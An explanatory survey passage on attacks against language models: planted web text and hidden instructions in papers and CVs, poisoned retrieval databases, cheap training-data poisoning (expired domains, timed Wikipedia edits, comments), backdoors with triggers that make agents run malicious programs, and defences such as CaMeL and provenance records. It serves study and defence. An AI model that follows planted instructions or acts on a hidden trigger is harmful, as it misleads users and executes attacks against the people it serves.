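In most of their experiments, Nestaas and colleagues told the chatbots to look at the researchers' own website, whereas a real seller would first have to get a page into the search results. In one test without that instruction, they added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked highly, claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. Answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from Perplexity, an AI search service, then described the GitHub page as the most reliable source. Bing and Perplexity often left out the laboratory's main website, even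 though it ranked first in the search results. These tests date from early 2024, and Microsoft said at the time that it was adding protections.

### Getting retrieved and changing the answer

Many organisations connect a language model to a database of their own documents or of pages collected from the web. A program called a retriever converts the question $Q$ and every stored text $T$ into lists of numbers, and scores each text by how well the two lists match:

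$$s(Q,T)=f_Q(Q)\cdot f_T(T)$$

The model receives the $k$ texts with the highest scores. With lists of only two numbers, a question might become (2, 1) and three honest texts (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). The texts score 7, 6 and 5, so a system with $k=2$ would use the first two. If an attacker plants a text at (4, 1), it scores 9 and displaces the text that scored 6. A second planted text at (3, 2) scores 8 and displaces the text that scored 7, so the model receives no honest texts.

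Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted text has to meet. The retriever must select it for the chosen question, and the model must then give the attacker's answer. They wrote each text in two parts, one for each condition, and compared the result with simpler texts. This table shows what happened on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with a database drawn from Wikipedia, when they planted five texts per question and the system retrieved five:

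| What the planted texts contained | Share of retrieved texts that were planted | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the question | 100% | 3% |
| Only support for the false answer | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| Both parts | 96% | 97% |

The two-part texts, which contained misinformation but no instructions, therefore worked better than the texts with instructions, and they did so on the two other question sets as well. The full results below are for PaLM 2, a Google model, with 100 questions from each set:

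| Question set | Texts in the database | Success without access to the retriever | Success with the retriever's parameters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 90% |

The attacker never queried the target's retriever or language model. Giving the attacker all of the retriever's parameters, which is more than any number of queries would reveal, didn't raise the success rate. A text that closely resembles a question will probably score well with any competent retriever, so the attacker had little to learn from the target's own. The size of the database made little difference either. The attack without access to the retriever succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on a database of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

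But the setup favored the attacker. Five planted texts could fill all five places in the search results, so the model rarely had any honest text to compare them with. Success fell when the system retrieved more texts than the attacker had planted. Success was also lower, at 52% to 72%, against an agent that worked in several steps and chose its own searches. Zou and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could get the texts into the database. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) relaxes that assumption somewhat, with an attack that plants only one text per question.

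### Tests closer to working systems

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confundo* that earlier experiments left out two ordinary features of these systems. First, the systems cut long documents into chunks before storing them, and a cut can fall in the middle of the planted text. Second, users rarely phrase a question exactly as the attacker expected, and slightly rewording it could halve an attack's success. *DisarmRAG* (2025) also reports that earlier attacks fail under realistic configurations.

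Hu and colleagues trained a small language model to write planted texts that would overcome both problems. They rewarded the model when a text worked on a simulated retrieval system, including after they reworded the question or split the text in two. They then planted one text per question in a separate system that stored text in 128-token chunks and retrieved three at a time. On questions about Harry Potter, their texts succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% for the best earlier method. Rewording the questions reduced their texts' success rate to 81%.

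Length probably explains part of the difference. The earlier method's texts averaged 115 words, which usually comes to more than 128 tokens, so the system would nearly always cut them. The new texts averaged 31 words, or about 40 tokens. If the cuts fall at random, a text of that length has only about a 30% chance of being cut.

These attackers didn't query the target either. Their simulation used three public retrievers and an open language model with 0.6 billion parameters, yet the planted texts succeeded 86% to 92% of the time against much larger models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Querying the target could have raised the success rate by at most 14 percentage points. Opinions were harder to change than facts, but on controversial questions the texts still raised the share of negative answers from 6% to 60%, while earlier methods reached 10% at most.

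Hu and colleagues built the systems they attacked, as Zou and colleagues had, and put the planted text into the database themselves. Their results show what can happen once a text is there, but getting it into a well-run company database may be the hardest part of an attack.

### What feedback from a model adds

An attacker can use feedback from a model to choose between versions of a text, even if that model isn't the target. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed this for jailbreaks in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used the parameters of open models to find strings of text that made those models answer harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models. The strings worked up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on PaLM 2, but 2.1% on Claude.

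They suggested that the rate was high on OpenAI's models because Vicuna, one of the open models, had learned from ChatGPT's outputs and may have inherited some of its weaknesses. If so, Vicuna acted as a substitute model, and its developers had already made the queries for a different purpose. In these attacks the user types the text, so the results don't directly show how well planted text would transfer.

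Scores from the target would be a better guide, but several companies had restricted them by 2025. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) found in *Fun-tuning* that a service for fine-tuning Google's Gemini models reported a similar signal, the training loss, which measures how far a model is from producing the answers a customer wants it to learn. An attacker could use this number to compare thousands of candidate texts, much as a spammer could use a filter's score.

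Labunets and colleagues took 40 examples of hidden instructions from a public benchmark and searched for extra text that would make the models follow the instructions more often. To find out how much the reported loss helped, they ran the same search with random numbers in its place.

| Method | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original instructions | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Random changes, best version kept | 43.8% | 61.3% |
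| Changes guided by the reported loss, best version kept | 65.3% | 82.0% |

This is one of the few experiments with language models that measures the value of feedback separately from the value of the attack as a whole. Using the reported loss to guide the search raised the success rate by about 21 percentage points on both models. The gain from random changes is harder to interpret, because Labunets and colleagues tested each version 20 times and reported the best of 45 rounds. A text with a true success rate of 30% has about a 90% chance of scoring 50% or more in at least one of those rounds by luck. The guided search benefited from the same luck, so comparing the two searches is still fair.

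Attacking each example took 90 requests to the fine-tuning service, with 1,000 candidate texts in each request, and 15 or 60 hours depending on the model. The whole set of attacks cost less than $10. Where the instructions were meant to send the user to a phishing site, the attack succeeded in only about 10% to 20% of cases. In April 2025, Google restricted the service so that customers could no longer match the reported losses to individual texts, which also took some control away from developers with legitimate uses.

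The attacker's knowledge of one model did not help against a later one. Texts optimised on Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded more than 80% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but so did texts with random changes. Labunets and colleagues suspect that the newer model was better at following instructions, including planted ones.

An attacker can also choose better wording without a score. Nestaas and colleagues found that a page whose text closely matched the user's request became the only product in Bing's answer 36% of the time, compared with 0% to 9% for other wordings. An attacker would need to know what users ask, but could learn that from ordinary search data. Kawada and Kellis (2026) found in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that wrong answers in a text were most convincing to a model when they matched mistakes it would normally make. This finding does give an attacker a reason to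 query the model, because its answers could reveal those mistakes, as with the comparisons of conflicting documents described earlier.

### Planted text outside the laboratory

The clearest cases from 2025 are crude. Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions in academic papers telling AI reviewers to give a positive review. The *New York Times* reported that job applicants were hiding similar instructions in their CVs. An applicant usually can't query an employer's screening system and gets only one chance to pass it, so attempts like these rely on instructions that might work on any model.

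The best-known possible case on a larger scale is Pravda (Russian for "truth"), a network of pro-Russian websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread. In NewsGuard's report on the results, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) concluded that the network was deliberately trying to influence chatbots through the data they retrieve. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming", according to the news site Nukta.

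According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda*, the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33.5% of their answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%. The network had spread its articles across 150 web domains. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources, and that ChatGPT and Gemini drew on the network's content without mentioning its links to Russia. Chatbots that never retrieve a Pravda page could therefore still pick up the claims from Wikipedia, either by retrieving its articles or by being trained on them.

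Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed NewsGuard's interpretation in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their smaller test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the claims were unverified or disputed. They attributed these references to "data voids", topics on which reputable sources have published little. A chatbot searching for such a topic may find a Pravda article because it finds almost nothing else.

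The 33.5% and 5% figures differ partly because the two groups asked different questions. NewsGuard chose claims the network was known to have spread, and some of its questions assumed the claim was true or asked for an article promoting it. Its result shows how chatbots can fail on the network's own material, while the 5% figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user would encounter. Neither figure establishes what the network's owners intended.

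The two explanations can both be true. A network could aim its articles at chatbots and succeed only where reliable sources are scarce. In that case, an attacker would benefit from knowing which topics have few reliable sources, and could look for such topics by asking chatbots questions and checking which sites they cite. But a search engine would reveal much the same gaps, and a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many of them without having to look for them.

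### Separating instructions from data

The most direct defence against hidden instructions is to help the model tell them apart from the material it is working on. Developers can mark untrusted text before the model reads it, or train the model to ignore instructions in it. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) reported that marking reduced the success rate of their test attacks from over 50% to under 2%, with minimal effect on the model's ordinary work.

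*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapted to each of 12 published defences, including this kind of marking, defeated most of them more than 90% of the time.

Even a perfect separation of instructions from data wouldn't stop a page that only misinforms or promotes, because such a page contains no instructions for the model to ignore. Nestaas and colleagues point out that it can be hard to tell which pages are malicious. A shop that describes its phones as "the best and cheapest" because customers search for those words is doing normal search engine optimisation, but may still mislead a chatbot.

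Simple defenses have done little to stop misinformation. In the *PoisonedRAG* experiments, rewording each question before retrieval reduced the attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions. A filter for unnatural writing could not reliably separate planted texts from legitimate ones, because a language model had written most of the planted text and it read normally. Hu and colleagues' texts still succeeded 78% of the time after another program reordered the retrieved texts by relevance.

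### Limiting what an agent can do

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully fix prompt injection, and advised them to limit the damage it can do. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), limits what can happen if the model follows a planted instruction.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a colleague the report she requested in her last email. CaMeL uses two models and a conventional program:

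1. The planning model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a fixed list of steps, such as finding the email, getting the report's name from it, finding the file and sending it to the colleague.
2. The reading model sees the email but can't use any tools. It can only return the piece of information that the plan calls for.
3. The program carries out the steps. It keeps a record of where each piece of information came from and checks it against security rules before doing anything with consequences.

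If the email also contains an instruction to send the user's contacts to a stranger, the program doesn't send them, because the plan has no such step. The email could still name a confidential file instead of the report, but the program would check whether the colleague is allowed to see that file before sending it.

On AgentDojo, a standard test for assistants that handle untrusted data, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Its fixed plan can't cover a request to do whatever an email asks, because the planning model has no access to the email's text. CaMeL also doesn't stop a false statement in an email from ending up in a summary, because the user asked for the summary. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) applies information-flow control, the general idea behind CaMeL's tracking, to poisoned retrieval.

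### Requiring independent sources

A system can resist misinformation more easily if it doesn't depend on a single text. Nestaas and colleagues discuss a method by Xiang and colleagues in which a model answers the question several times, each time using a different group of retrieved texts. The system then combines the answers to limit the influence of any one text. This method resembles the voting defence for training data.

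Voting works only while planted texts are in the minority. In the main *PoisonedRAG* test, they took almost all of the five places, so a vote would have confirmed the false answer. Voting also makes a system less useful, because a system that requires several sources to agree can't give a correct answer found in only one reliable source. Nestaas and colleagues note that it is unclear how to apply voting when a user asks for a recommendation, since each seller's page may favour a different product.

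The system also has to know which sources are independent. Counting each website as one vote would have given the Pravda network 150 votes.

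## From 2023: poisoned data in web collections and purchased datasets

A web page written for chatbots to retrieve affects only the answers that draw on it, and only until someone takes it down. If the same page gets into a training set, it can influence every model trained on that set. But a crawler has to collect the page first, and the page then has to get through several filters.

### From a web page to a training set

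Many developers of language models start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3 and all of those in FineWeb and DCLM, three open training sets. Developers extract the main text of each page, discard pages in unwanted languages, apply simple rules (against very short or repetitive pages, for example) and remove duplicates. Often they also use a classifier that scores writing quality, but a fluent page of false statements can pass all of these steps.

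Publishers of image datasets often release a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, because storing and publishing billions of images would be expensive and might infringe copyright. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from those addresses. Wikipedia, by contrast, regularly releases a snapshot of all its articles, which developers train on.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found a way to poison each kind of dataset. They asked whether an attacker could alter the training data, which hundreds of earlier papers had assumed in order to study the effects.

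### Buying expired domains

When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and decide what its addresses return. The dataset's list still includes those addresses, so anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new owner's images with the old captions. Carlini and colleagues call this "split-view poisoning" because the dataset's publisher and the later user see different things at the same address.

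They measured how much of each dataset an attacker could control this way:

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | An attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |

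Controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000, cost only $60 a year. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and some of its domains had expired by the day it was released.

This attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To find out how many people do so, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests they received, returning an error message each time. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

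They also tested the effect on a model, using their own copy of LAION-400M. After they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset), the trained model misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker intended 60% of the time. In another test, a safety filter flagged a chosen picture as unsuitable over 90% of the time. An attacker can't change the captions but can buy domains whose images already have suitable captions. The attacker can choose these domains without querying a model, because the published list shows exactly what the dataset contains, which is much more than the membership tests described earlier could reveal.

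Carlini and colleagues searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already poisoned them this way and found none. The closest case was a domain reseller whose site returned an advertisement in place of every image.

Publishers can defend against this by including a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes at all. The person downloading the image recomputes the code and discards the image if the codes don't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the publishers of six datasets added hashes, and the most popular download program gained an option to check the hashes. However, three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

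Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Websites had presumably resized or recompressed most of the others. A user who checked the hashes would lose 1.8 million images, nearly all of them probably harmless. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design an image to match the original's perceptual hash.

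### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random time is unlikely to end up in a snapshot. But Wikipedia copied articles into its snapshots in a predictable order on a published schedule. Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be copied, in most cases to within about half an hour. An attacker could edit the article shortly before then, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer undid it minutes later.

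They conservatively estimated from 18 months of past edits that such an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. The figure was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they examined, and reached 25.3% for one. They made no edits themselves, and expected bans and editing limits to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

The attack would affect more of a training set if more of the set came from Wikipedia. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) put Wikipedia's share of the data for OLMo, an open language model, at 4.3%, so the attack could reach about 0.27% of that data. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3 dataset, so the same attack would reach about 0.004% of them.

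Carlini and colleagues suggested two defences to Wikipedia. It could copy articles in random order, so that nobody could predict when a particular article would be copied. If the copying were spread over 24 hours and volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, this would protect about 90% of articles. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors made during that time. Editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would reduce the vandalism that gets through by a factor of five. Neither defence would help much against subtle falsehoods that editors don't notice.

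### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker may not need to own a page or edit an encyclopaedia, because many sites let visitors post comments. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment ends up in a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included})=P(\text{page has comments})\times P(\text{comment is extracted})\times P(\text{page passes the filters})$$

They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. They replaced existing comments with short questions and answers in their own copies of the pages, rather than posting anything. The text extraction program kept 71.9% of these, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters used for Dolma 3. Multiplying the three percentages gives about 0.13%, the share of all the pages on which inserted text would survive extraction and filtering.

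At that rate, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the training set with the poison included. Most of those pages have nowhere to comment, so one who skipped them would need to post only about 6,300 comments, each on a different page.

The filters removed most pages, whether or not they were poisoned. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than the poisoned ones. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, and a short comment changes little on a long page. Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they didn't work because Common Crawl doesn't store their contents.

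These estimates come from one set of filters, and the true chance is lower if websites block automated comments. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In one test, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but left about two-thirds of the false claims.

### From a percentage to a number

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models into chatbots on clean data. They tried four attacks, three of which used a backdoor with a secret phrase as the trigger:

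| Attack | Intended behaviour | Did it survive fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Writes gibberish after the trigger | Yes, in up to 100% of answers |
| Context extraction | Repeats its private instructions after the trigger | Yes |
| Jailbreaking | Answers harmful requests after the trigger | No |
| Belief manipulation | Prefers one product, or states a false fact, with no trigger | Yes |

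The gibberish attack still worked when Zhang and colleagues poisoned only 0.001% of the tokens. They warn that they trained on about a twentieth of the data used in the full OLMo run, so their models may have been too weak to learn the more complicated behaviour that jailbreaking requires.

Medical misinformation can also affect a model at that rate. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with false claims about vaccines, using 2,000 articles that a language model had written for about $5. The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content. The study's poisoned models did as well as unpoisoned ones on standard medical tests.

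If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, attacking a large model can look impractical, because developers train larger models on more text and the attacker would have to publish more to keep up. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters to test whether attackers need a fixed percentage. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, and was meant to teach the model to write gibberish whenever it encountered the trigger.

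With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every size. With 100, it didn't. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a very different share of the training data for each model:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 documents |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

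A possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the additional clean data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models to answer harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

If 250 documents are enough, one person could write them, whereas poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's data would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

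It also affects which defences make sense. A rule that no website may supply more than 0.01% of the data would still have let one site supply the 13-billion-parameter model with 60 times as much poison as the attack needed. Filters would have to catch nearly all poisoned documents, because an attacker could offset a filter that caught 90% of them by publishing 2,500 instead of 250.

The evidence doesn't establish 250 as a universal threshold. Writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it would persist through the training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) proposes that how poisoning scales depends on the training regime, in which case the number may vary.

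### Poison that reaches an agent

A backdoor could do more harm in an agent, a model that can run commands on a user's computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for three models, then trained them as agents on clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a malicious program when a trigger appeared. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant, for example on a web page. The other was ordinary text that would already be on the target's computer.

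| Parameters | Success with the rare trigger | Success with the ordinary trigger |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

In these figures, an attack counts as successful if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a 92.7% success rate would mean about 8% per attempt, which would still be serious for an agent with many users.

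Documents that stated the malicious rule as fact worked much better than sample conversations in which an assistant followed it. For the largest model with the ordinary trigger, the success rates were 92.7% and 3.2% respectively. The more effective poison is also harder to filter out, because factual prose is harder to recognise than a transcript of an attack.

However, the amount of poison was large. Hu and colleagues equate 0.0005% of their data with 2,500 documents, so 0.1% would be about half a million documents. In a single training run with only 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of requests. A behaviour that has to survive several rounds of training may therefore need far more than 250 documents.

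The effect of model size isn't settled either. Hu and colleagues found that larger models retained their backdoor better. Graf and colleagues found the opposite with comments that promoted one company over another. Poisoning 0.1% of the data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the promoted company by 19 percentage points, but fine-tuning on clean data reduced this increase to 2.6 points. The smallest model retained 7.4 points. The two groups planted different behaviours and measured them differently, so both results could be right.

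### Suppliers, annotators and users

Much fine-tuning data comes from contractors. If poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset, the smaller size of these datasets doesn't by itself make it easier. But a contractor can write poisoned examples in exactly the format the developer will use, and those examples will enter late in training, with less training on clean data afterward to weaken their effect. Souly and colleagues note that there has been less research on how easily an attacker could infiltrate such a supplier.

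Rando and Tramèr studied a dishonest annotator in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers train a "reward model" on these choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores higher. The dishonest annotator adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the harmful answer as the better one.

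Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. But the chatbot learned the backdoor reliably only when the annotator poisoned about 5%, apparently because the two-stage process weakens the poison. One annotator among hundreds would rarely supply 5% of the comparisons, although a compromised labelling company might.

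Ordinary users can supply poisoned data through feedback, as they did with Tay, and programmers can supply it through public code repositories, which developers collect to train coding models. Organisations may also acquire a model that was trained on poisoned data. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that medical researchers tend to share trained models because training is expensive, so a hospital could be affected by poisoned data it never saw.

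### Traits passed on in unrelated data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. They can filter this text for errors and harmful content, but it may still pass on traits of the model that wrote it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, which never mentioned the animal. The student then often named the same animal when asked for its favourite.

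Cloud and colleagues found this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. It generally disappeared when the teacher and student started from different base models. To use it, an attacker would therefore need a teacher closely related to the developer's model. Querying might help here, because the tests that compare models' possible outputs can sometimes show whether a service runs a known open model.

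*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. If that is right, developers who train all the parameters may be less exposed to the effect. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation is hard to check for its models.

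### Poisoning as protest

The best-documented deliberate attempts to poison AI training data come from people who object to AI training. Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, subtly alters an artist's pictures so that image generators trained on them learn the wrong associations. In its developers' tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a generator's response to a particular prompt. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in five days.

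More recent tools target language models. Poison Fountain, released in December 2025, generates plausible text and code containing deliberate errors. Website owners can serve this material to AI crawlers in place of their own pages. "Tarpits" such as Nepenthes trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced this material to Common Crawl, where they found 564 distinct documents from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. One Nepenthes page was also in FineWeb, which developers use for training.

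The group then checked samples of Poison Fountain's output by hand and found errors in 66.5% of the code. But 93.6% of the code passed a public set of filters for training data, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code. The filters check whether a document looks normal, so they can miss errors in code that is formatted correctly. Only 16.4% of the tarpits' text passed the filters for text, but a trivial change to its punctuation raised this to 91.9%.

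None of this shows that the protesters have damaged a model. The 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues all taught the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors vary from one document to the next, and 564 documents with different errors wouldn't necessarily teach a model anything in particular. Poison Fountain's developer also wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit community, so the campaign may be smaller than it appears. Only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues identified on Reddit involved data poisoning in this sense, which mostly excludes Nightshade.

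Supporters of poisoning argue that AI companies use people's work without consent and then compete with them. Crawlers can ignore a request not to collect a page, but a poisoned page harms whoever collects it. Nightshade's developers hoped to make training on unlicensed images expensive enough that companies would pay for licences. On this view, poisoning does not threaten companies that obtain permission.

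That argument is stronger for Nightshade than for tools that feed poisoned data into public archives. An artist who alters her own pictures affects mainly people who train on those pictures. Common Crawl, however, also supplies university researchers and small companies, who may be less able than a large laboratory to find poisoned data. If a model did learn the errors, users who relied on its code or advice would be the most likely to suffer.

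Of 14 posts in pro-AI communities that criticised the tools, six questioned whether they work and none objected to them in principle. Other researchers have found that simple processing, such as enlarging a picture, can weaken the protection image tools provide.

### What queries add to poisoning

There seems to be no public record of an attacker who queried a model through an API, used the answers to design poisoned data and then got that data into a developer's training set. The experiments on web data didn't involve this sequence either. The attackers in those experiments knew only what developers publish about the model. The simplest attacks still worked almost every time once the poison was in the training data, so queries could hardly have improved their design.

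Queries might help an attacker choose a topic, but a web search would reveal much the same gaps, as it would for the Pravda network. Queries are even less useful for getting text past quality filters. Some developers publish their filters, so an attacker can test documents on them offline as often as needed. Graf and colleagues warn that this openness makes such projects easier to study. When the filters are private, an attacker can't observe them directly by querying the finished model, because its answers don't show which documents the filters rejected.

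Queries provide information that is hard to get another way only after training, when an attacker can use the trigger on a new release to see whether the poison worked. A negative result would be hard to interpret, since the crawler may have missed the page, a filter may have removed it, or later training may have weakened the poison's effect. The attacker would then have to wait for another release to try again, whereas a spammer could test thousands of messages in the time a developer takes to train one large model.

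### Controlling what gets into the data

Hashes can show that a file hasn't changed since someone approved it, but not that it was harmless when approved. Pages from the open web usually have no approved version to compare with.

Provenance records show where every document came from, when the crawler collected it and who has processed it since. If a source later proves malicious, a developer with these records can find everything that came from it and leave that material out of the next model's training data.

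Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the rest of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. Carlini and colleagues raise the possibility of accepting a claim only if it appears on many websites. As with votes among retrieved texts, this works only if the websites are independent.

Developers can check purchased data more strictly because they know who supplied it. They can give the same comparison to annotators from different companies, limit how many examples each person contributes, and look for people whose judgements differ from everyone else's on one kind of prompt. These checks would make the attack described by Rando and Tramèr harder, though a supplier that controlled all the annotators could still make their answers agree.

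### Testing the finished model

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. In the experiments on agents, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one. These poisoned models never ran the malicious command on a standard set of ordinary requests.

In the 2024 study of pretraining, Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers add harmless backdoors to their own training data at several known rates. Testing the finished model for these backdoors would show how much poison survives a company's whole training process, which outside researchers can't measure.

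Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what an agent can do and checking each command before it runs. This protects against malicious commands from either poisoned training data or a web page the agent has just read, but it can't correct false information that appears only in the model's answers. Alber and colleagues checked medical models' answers against a database of established relationships between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. This caught 91.9% of harmful content, but few other subjects have such a database.

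### Official guidance and legal duties

In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. It covers both attacks that Carlini and colleagues described. The agencies recommend that organisations verify data with hashes and digital signatures, keep a tamper-resistant record of its origin, and check datasets before using them. They also suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. The guidance isn't binding, and a supplier can honestly certify a dataset that contains undiscovered poisoned data.

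The European Union's AI Act imposes duties mainly on those responsible for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to manage the training data properly, including documenting how they collected it and where it came from. The data must also be as free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. It doesn't prescribe particular techniques.

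These articles don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices. By then, developers may have trained several more generations of models on data they are collecting now.

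## 2019 to 2026: detecting and limiting the queries that map a model

Filters and provenance records protect training data whether or not an attacker has used the model. A company that hosts a model can also intervene earlier, because anyone mapping the model through its API has to send the company queries. The company can put less information in each answer, look for patterns in the queries, or alter its answers to make them bad training data. These measures do nothing against an attacker who relies on public information or on transfer from other models.

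### Returning less

A classifier with two classes that returns only a label has two possible answers, so each query yields at most one bit of information. If it returns a probability rounded to two decimal places, there are 101 possible answers, and each query can yield up to 6.7 bits. Suppose an attacker wants to recover ten parameters to about six decimal digits each, or 20 bits. That is 200 bits in all, which sets a minimum number of queries:

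| What the API returns | Possible answers | Most information per query | Fewest queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Label only | 2 | 1 bit | 200 |
| Probability to two decimal places | 101 | 6.7 bits | 31 |
| Probability to four decimal places | 10,001 | 13.3 bits | 16 |

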